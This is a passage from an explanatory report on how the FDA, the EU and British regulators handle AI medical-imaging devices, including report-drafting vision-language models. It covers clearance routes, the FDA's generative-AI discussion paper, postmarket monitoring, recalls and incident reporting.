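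Restoring the old disclaimers would probably do little, because people soon learn to skip a sentence that appears under every answer. A specific instruction is more likely to be useful, such as "This could be a melanoma, and a photograph can't rule it out, so have a doctor look at it within two weeks." It tells the patient what to do even if the diagnosis the chatbot ranks first is wrong.

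## What regulators require before and after release

Chatbot companies decide for themselves whether to include such an instruction, because a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a medical device under US law. If a company sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing moles, it would normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### When software becomes a medical device

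In the United States, software is a medical device under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA infers the maker's intention from the product's labelling, its advertising and how the company sells it. The agency doesn't usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing.

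A general-purpose chatbot can describe an X-ray because it can describe almost any picture, so its maker can argue that users chose to ask it for a diagnosis and that the company never offered one. OpenAI, for example, says its consumer health service is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. This argument weakens the more a company promotes its chatbot for reading scans, and a disclaimer would not settle the matter if the company's advertising contradicted it.

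Section 520(o) of the same Act excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. It does not cover software intended to analyse medical images, so a company that sells hospitals a vision-language model for reading X-rays cannot rely on the exclusion. A program that suggests diagnoses from a written radiology report might qualify, even if it runs on the same model.

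Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates a product's functions, and that a language model becomes part of a device when a maker gives it a medical purpose. A hospital chatbot could therefore contain a regulated function that reads X-rays and an unregulated one that writes appointment letters.

### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

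Most moderate-risk devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) process, which takes its name from a section of the Act. The maker picks a predicate, an earlier device that is already legally on the market, and has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The argument has three parts:

1. The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. Its technology is the same, or the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness.
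3. Where the technology differs, test results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Makers usually test image software on stored scans, sometimes with a reader study. The FDA can ask for a study in patients, but makers can often show equivalence without one. A cleared device may therefore have no evidence from prospective use.

This is reasonable when a new program does the same narrow job as an old one that has worked well. But the predicate may itself have reached the market without a trial, and small losses in accuracy can accumulate. Suppose the first program detects 90% of pneumothoraces, and each successor may be up to 3 percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor could detect only 75%, even though every comparison looked acceptable. A reviewer can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum detection rate.

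Systems that draft whole reports fit the process less easily because their intended use is broader than that of a program that flags a pneumothorax. A maker without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo process, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. A device authorized this way can then serve as a predicate for others, so the evidence the FDA accepts for the first system that drafts full reports could influence what it asks of later makers.

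The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Innolitics describes a narrow language-model product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process in December 2025. Users interact with the product in ordinary language, but a fixed protocol determines what it does. This design is much easier to compare with older software than a model that answers any question about any scan.

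### DeepHealth, First Read and Harrison.ai

In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software from DeepHealth, which allows the company to market it in the United States for the use described in the clearance. DeepHealth cannot rely on that clearance to market the software for a substantially different use, and the decision does not validate other companies' chest X-ray models.

Two report-writing products have received breakthrough device designation, which comes much earlier than authorisation. The FDA gives this status to devices that could diagnose or treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively than existing options. The maker gets more contact with FDA staff and priority when it applies for authorisation, but it still has to submit its evidence and cannot sell the product on the basis of the designation alone.

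Aidoc announced in June 2026 that First Read had received the FDA's breakthrough device designation for analysing chest X-rays and drafting report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Aidoc's later evaluation, which found fewer important discrepancies in reports, also covered CT. Harrison.ai received the designation in November for software that drafts reports on complex scans. Yesil writes in *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (2026) that clinical validation must still come before hospitals build such software into their work. The designation is not authorisation, though a hospital that read "FDA breakthrough" in a sales brochure could easily mistake it for that.

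### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the FDA defines generative AI broadly enough to include any model that produces new text, so the paper covers vision-language models that write reports. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

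FDA guidance on generative AI devices may take a long time. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. Until then, makers will probably learn what the FDA expects from its decisions on individual products.

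#### The two-axis risk scheme

The paper suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. The FDA could then ask for more evidence as the two ratings rise.

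Innolitics describes some of the FDA's examples, in which advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rate as lower risk than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

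The scheme is harder to apply to a drafted X-ray report. "Large right pneumothorax" is a description, so a maker could call the draft non-directive. But an emergency doctor may treat the patient because of those words, so another maker could rate the same draft as directing action. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raises this problem in general terms in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and asks for clear criteria with worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would tempt makers to design products around the boundaries rather than the risks.

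The FDA suggests that functions for patients may deserve a higher risk rating because patients can't check the output. The Chamber objects to treating these functions as riskier by default, arguing that a tool offering information for a later appointment is much less risky than one recommending an immediate change of medicine. This distinction is fair, but it works poorly when a tool wrongly tells a patient that nothing is wrong. A patient who reads that a melanoma is harmless may never make the appointment at which a doctor would have caught the mistake.

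According to Innolitics, the FDA would not lower the rating just because the software adds "talk to your doctor". The agency would also count excessive caution as a fault, so a chatbot could not earn a good result by sending everyone to hospital.

#### Tests of competence

Testers cannot try every question that a user might ask, so the paper takes medical training as its model. Medical schools examine doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise them with patients, and reassess them later. The FDA suggests starting with laboratory tests of ten abilities. Innolitics lists them in four groups:

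| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the permitted task when a user pushes or manipulates the system; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge; gathering information and considering alternatives; calculations; clear communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers across repeated runs, rewordings and changes in input order; performance across patient groups |
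| Acting on its own | Safe planning, detecting faulty tools and asking a person before taking irreversible steps |

Several of these tests would catch failures described earlier. For example, changing the input order would have revealed that MedGemma's brain tumour diagnosis changed when the two labels swapped places. But none of the ten, as Innolitics lists them, is specifically about reading an image. A tester could include wrong-side errors and missing images under general task accuracy, or leave them out. For vision-language models, the FDA should explicitly name tests for both.

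The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because passing could suggest that a system has a doctor's general ability. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in the device's intended use. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the FDA would also choose tests to suit the intended use. But the Chamber is right about the danger, because a model that scores well on medical knowledge may still be unable to identify which side of a scan it is analyzing.

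The laboratory tests would be followed by clinical confirmation, for which the paper describes five methods of increasing rigour:

1. Test the device on stored data from real patients.
2. Run it silently on new cases.
3. Have trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The riskiest devices would need the most demanding evidence, and the FDA says some devices would not need a prospective study. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each position on the risk scheme would require, or how the scheme relates to the three existing device classes.

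The choice of comparator could matter as much as the type of study. For answers without a single correct wording, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". Suppose five radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them would be right about 94% of the time, so a system with 85% accuracy would beat the median radiologist but be well below the panel's accuracy. Real radiologists tend to miss the same difficult findings, so the panel's advantage would be smaller.

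Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, identifies an earlier problem in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a list of what the device must do, but the paper doesn't explain how to write such a list for a system whose answers vary. For a chest X-ray assistant, the list could include the findings it must report, the findings it must not attempt and the highest acceptable rate of draft reports that name the wrong side. Such a list would be much harder to write for a system that accepts any medical image.

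#### The model inside the device

The FDA would evaluate the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and settings. A good result for GPT-6 Astra or MedGemma alone would not be enough, because a developer can make a sound model unsafe by sending it the wrong image or giving it a bad prompt. The developer can also make it safer, for example by blocking requests without an image.

Device makers often know little about the model they buy. The FDA therefore suggests that model companies could voluntarily give the agency confidential information in a Foundation Model Device Master File. The file could cover the training data, known medical failures and a promise to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the model company's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe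 and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

Such a file could help show whether a public benchmark was in the training data, which outside testers can't determine. But the FDA acknowledges that model companies have little incentive to disclose this information. A company that earns most of its money from general use may prefer not to take part, unless device makers begin choosing suppliers partly on whether they do.

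#### The response

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The American Medical Association supports oversight that varies with risk (*AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*).

Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their case is strong for the model itself, because a hospital can't inspect its training data or prevent an update. It is weaker for errors that depend on local conditions. Only the hospital knows how carefully its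 radiologists check drafts at the end of a shift, so the developer can't do all of the evaluation.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if its maker promises stronger monitoring after release. Innolitics makes the case in favour. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and the version may be out of date by the time the product reaches hospitals. Monitoring continues as the model and the patients change, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Studies can also cost so much that a small company runs out of money before it sells anything. (Innolitics sells regulatory consulting to device makers and has campaigned for this change since 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

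Delay can also hurt patients. Yesil writes in a short commentary that imaging delays doubled between 2022 and 2024 as clinician burnout became critical, although a commentary is weak evidence for the exact figure. Where a hospital has too few radiologists, an X-ray showing a collapsed lung can wait in a queue, and even an imperfect system might bring it to a doctor's attention sooner.

One argument against accepting less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward is that it would expose patients to failures a study might have found first, and most of them would not know they were part of a test. Monitoring also finds a failure only if someone looks for it, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

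A simple calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the monitoring. Suppose a full trial would take a year. If the system is sound, releasing it now would prevent 10 injuries from late diagnoses during that year. If it is seriously flawed, it would cause 40 injuries a year until somebody withdrew it. Let q be the chance that it is flawed. Without monitoring, early release prevents more injuries than it causes when

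(1 − q) × 10 > q × 40,

which means when q is below 20%. If monitoring finds the flaw within three months, a flawed system causes only 10 injuries, and early release does better as long as q is below 50%. The trade can therefore be a good one, but only if the monitoring is fast and the maker acts on it.

A hospital also has options between a year-long trial and immediate release, such as a three-month silent run. In the same example, the silent run would prevent 2.5 fewer injuries than immediate release if the system was sound. If the system was flawed and the run revealed it, the hospital would avoid 10 injuries. The silent run would therefore be better than immediate release whenever q was above 20%, though it could still miss flaws that arise from automation bias.

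Another risk is that makers get easier testing requirements before release without having to do the monitoring expected in return. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of that monitoring, whereas the agency's ideas about testing before release seem to fit existing processes. She also notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

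Device companies have resisted broad monitoring duties. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA consultation, opposed new requirements that duplicated existing quality rules and wanted monitoring to depend on each device's risk. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed had also argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated review processes. If the FDA did reduce the evidence it requires before release, AdvaMed's argument would be much weaker, because existing quality rules were designed to work alongside that evidence.

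A petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asks the FDA to let companies with earlier 510(k) clearances for radiology AI add new capabilities without new 510(k) applications, provided they meet requirements for studies after release. Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, reports that the petition covers four types of device. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) describes these as older kinds of software for detection, diagnosis and triage.

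The FDA published its notice of the petition on 29 December 2025, and the American College of Radiology expected a decision around late April 2026. If the FDA agreed, it could amend the rules directly, without the usual consultation. The petition is reasonable in some respects, since a company with a cleared product has shown that it can run tests and maintain a quality system. But success in detecting one finding is weak evidence of success with another. MedGemma, for instance, found nearly all cases of atelectasis but missed most pneumothoraces.

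### Early recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, and recalls were more common among such devices.

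These devices include conventional image classifiers and scanners with some AI inside, and most are not vision-language models, so a hospital can't use the figures to estimate how often report-writing systems will fail. A recall may involve only a software fix or a new warning, without the company withdrawing its product.

The 43% may also reflect how recent many AI devices are. A device that has been on the market for ten months can only have had a recall within its first year, so a list with many new devices will show a high share of early recalls even if the risk stays constant over a device's life. A better measure would follow every device from the same starting point and count how many of those still on the market had a recall in each year.

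The link between early recalls and missing validation suggests that some of these problems could have been found before release, although supporters of the trade could say that early recalls show monitoring works, because someone noticed the problems quickly. The link does not prove that validation prevents recalls, since companies that skip it may also be careless in other ways. Still, a silent run in a few hospitals has a good chance of catching the kind of fault that appears in a product's first months of ordinary use.

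### Monitoring a model that can change

A company that supplies a model over the internet can replace it overnight without the hospital doing anything. The new version may be better on average but worse at diagnosing one disease or at telling left from right.

Device makers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests for each change and the results that would stop it. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This works well for planned improvements, such as adding scans from a new type of machine, but less well when a model supplier makes a change that the device maker didn't plan and may not know about. The FDA asks about such supplier changes in its discussion paper, and Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions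 and notice of changes in their contracts.

Makers can also detect silent changes by running the same stored cases every night, a method Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Suppose the set has 400 cases, and two or three answers normally change from one night to the next. If 20 change, the model has probably changed too, even if accuracy stayed the same because 10 answers became right and 10 became wrong. The cases have to remain private, so the contract must forbid the model supplier from training on them.

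A fixed set of cases can't reveal changes in the hospital, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. To detect these, clinicians need to audit a random sample of current reports against the images. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 reports a year and audits 1% of them. If the share of reports with an important error rose from 4% to 6%, the hospital would need about 680 audited reports for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Auditing that many would take about eight months, during which the system would make roughly 1,360 important errors beyond those expected at the 4% rate.

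In the earlier example of early release, detecting a serious flaw after eight months instead of three would lower the acceptable chance of such a flaw from 50% to about 27%. Ten hospitals of the same size could pool their results and collect 680 audited reports in about 25 days. Pooling would work only if they all used the same version and the fault affected all of them, so they should also keep each hospital's results separately.

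Random audits often miss rare errors. If 1 report in 1,000 named the wrong side of the body, an audit of 1,000 reports would have a 37% chance of finding none. Hospitals can add targeted checks, such as reviewing every case where a surgeon or a later scan contradicted the side in the report. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the auditing. A language model could read far more reports than a clinician, but the designers would have to test it against human auditors first and avoid using the model that wrote the reports.

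Many hospitals will struggle to do this work. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association said that current device rules don't fully address bias, invented findings and changes in performance. It also asked the agency to address shortages of money and equipment for monitoring, according to 24x7. Small and rural hospitals are likely to have the fewest staff to spare. A rule that relied on every hospital to audit its own reports could therefore protect patients least in the places with the fewest radiologists.

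On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) calls it the first in the world. The programme gives hospitals an outside framework for using these tools safely, but it assesses the facility, so it can't replace evidence that a particular model reads scans well.

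### Incident reports and Sonio Detect

Companies must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports can reveal unexpected problems but are a poor measure of how many errors occur.

In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026), Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may be unrelated to AI, because the list includes whole machines that can fail mechanically. As with the recalls, most of the devices are not vision-language models.

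One report, from June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, labelled fetal structures wrongly and linked them to the wrong body parts. It did not describe any harm to patients. Samsung Medison, which owns the software's maker, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety problem and that the FDA had not asked the company to take any action.

Neither side's statement settles whether the software was at fault. A single complaint may come from a user who misread the screen, and the absence of a request from the FDA doesn't show that the labels were right. Investigators would need the original images, the software version, the labels it produced and an expert's labels for the same images. They would also need the total number of examinations, because ten wrong labels would be alarming in 100 examinations but not in a million.

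The true number of errors could be much higher than the number of reports. A radiologist who corrects a draft report that names the wrong side of the body has no obvious reason to report the error, even though a colleague might miss the same mistake. If a model misses a cancer that another hospital diagnoses a year later, perhaps nobody will connect the two events. Conversely, publicity can lead to many reports about one product.

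The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its reporting system to AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A useful report on a vision-language model would include the image, the exact question, the model version, the full answer and what the doctor or patient did next. Without the question and the version, an engineer may not be able to reproduce the error. Software could record most of these details automatically, remove the patient's identity, and let a radiologist send the report with one click when correcting a draft.

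### Rules in the European Union and Britain

European rules also depend on the maker's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside them. If software is meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the EU's Medical Device Regulation usually puts it in class IIa or higher. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, reaching class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. The maker must provide a clinical evaluation, but this doesn't always require a new trial.

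The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess, including rules on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets 2 August 2028 instead. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the Act so that its high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025, cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright, so meeting them does not show that a model can read a scan.

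In Great Britain, older device regulations still let makers of some medical software place it in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The MHRA has said it plans to move more software into higher classes. It also accepts many devices that have met EU requirements, and Northern Ireland still follows EU device rules. In 2023 the agency said that a language model without medical claims was unlikely to count as a medical device, but that one developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably would.

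Britain has been quicker to strengthen the rules for products already in use. Since 16 June 2025, makers selling devices in Great Britain have had to collect and analyse data on how their products perform, and they normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. How much these duties help with a diagnostic model depends on whether hospitals can tell the maker which answers were wrong. The device rules do not cover a chatbot with no medical purpose, so they do not require its maker to find out what happened to patients who asked it about their scans.
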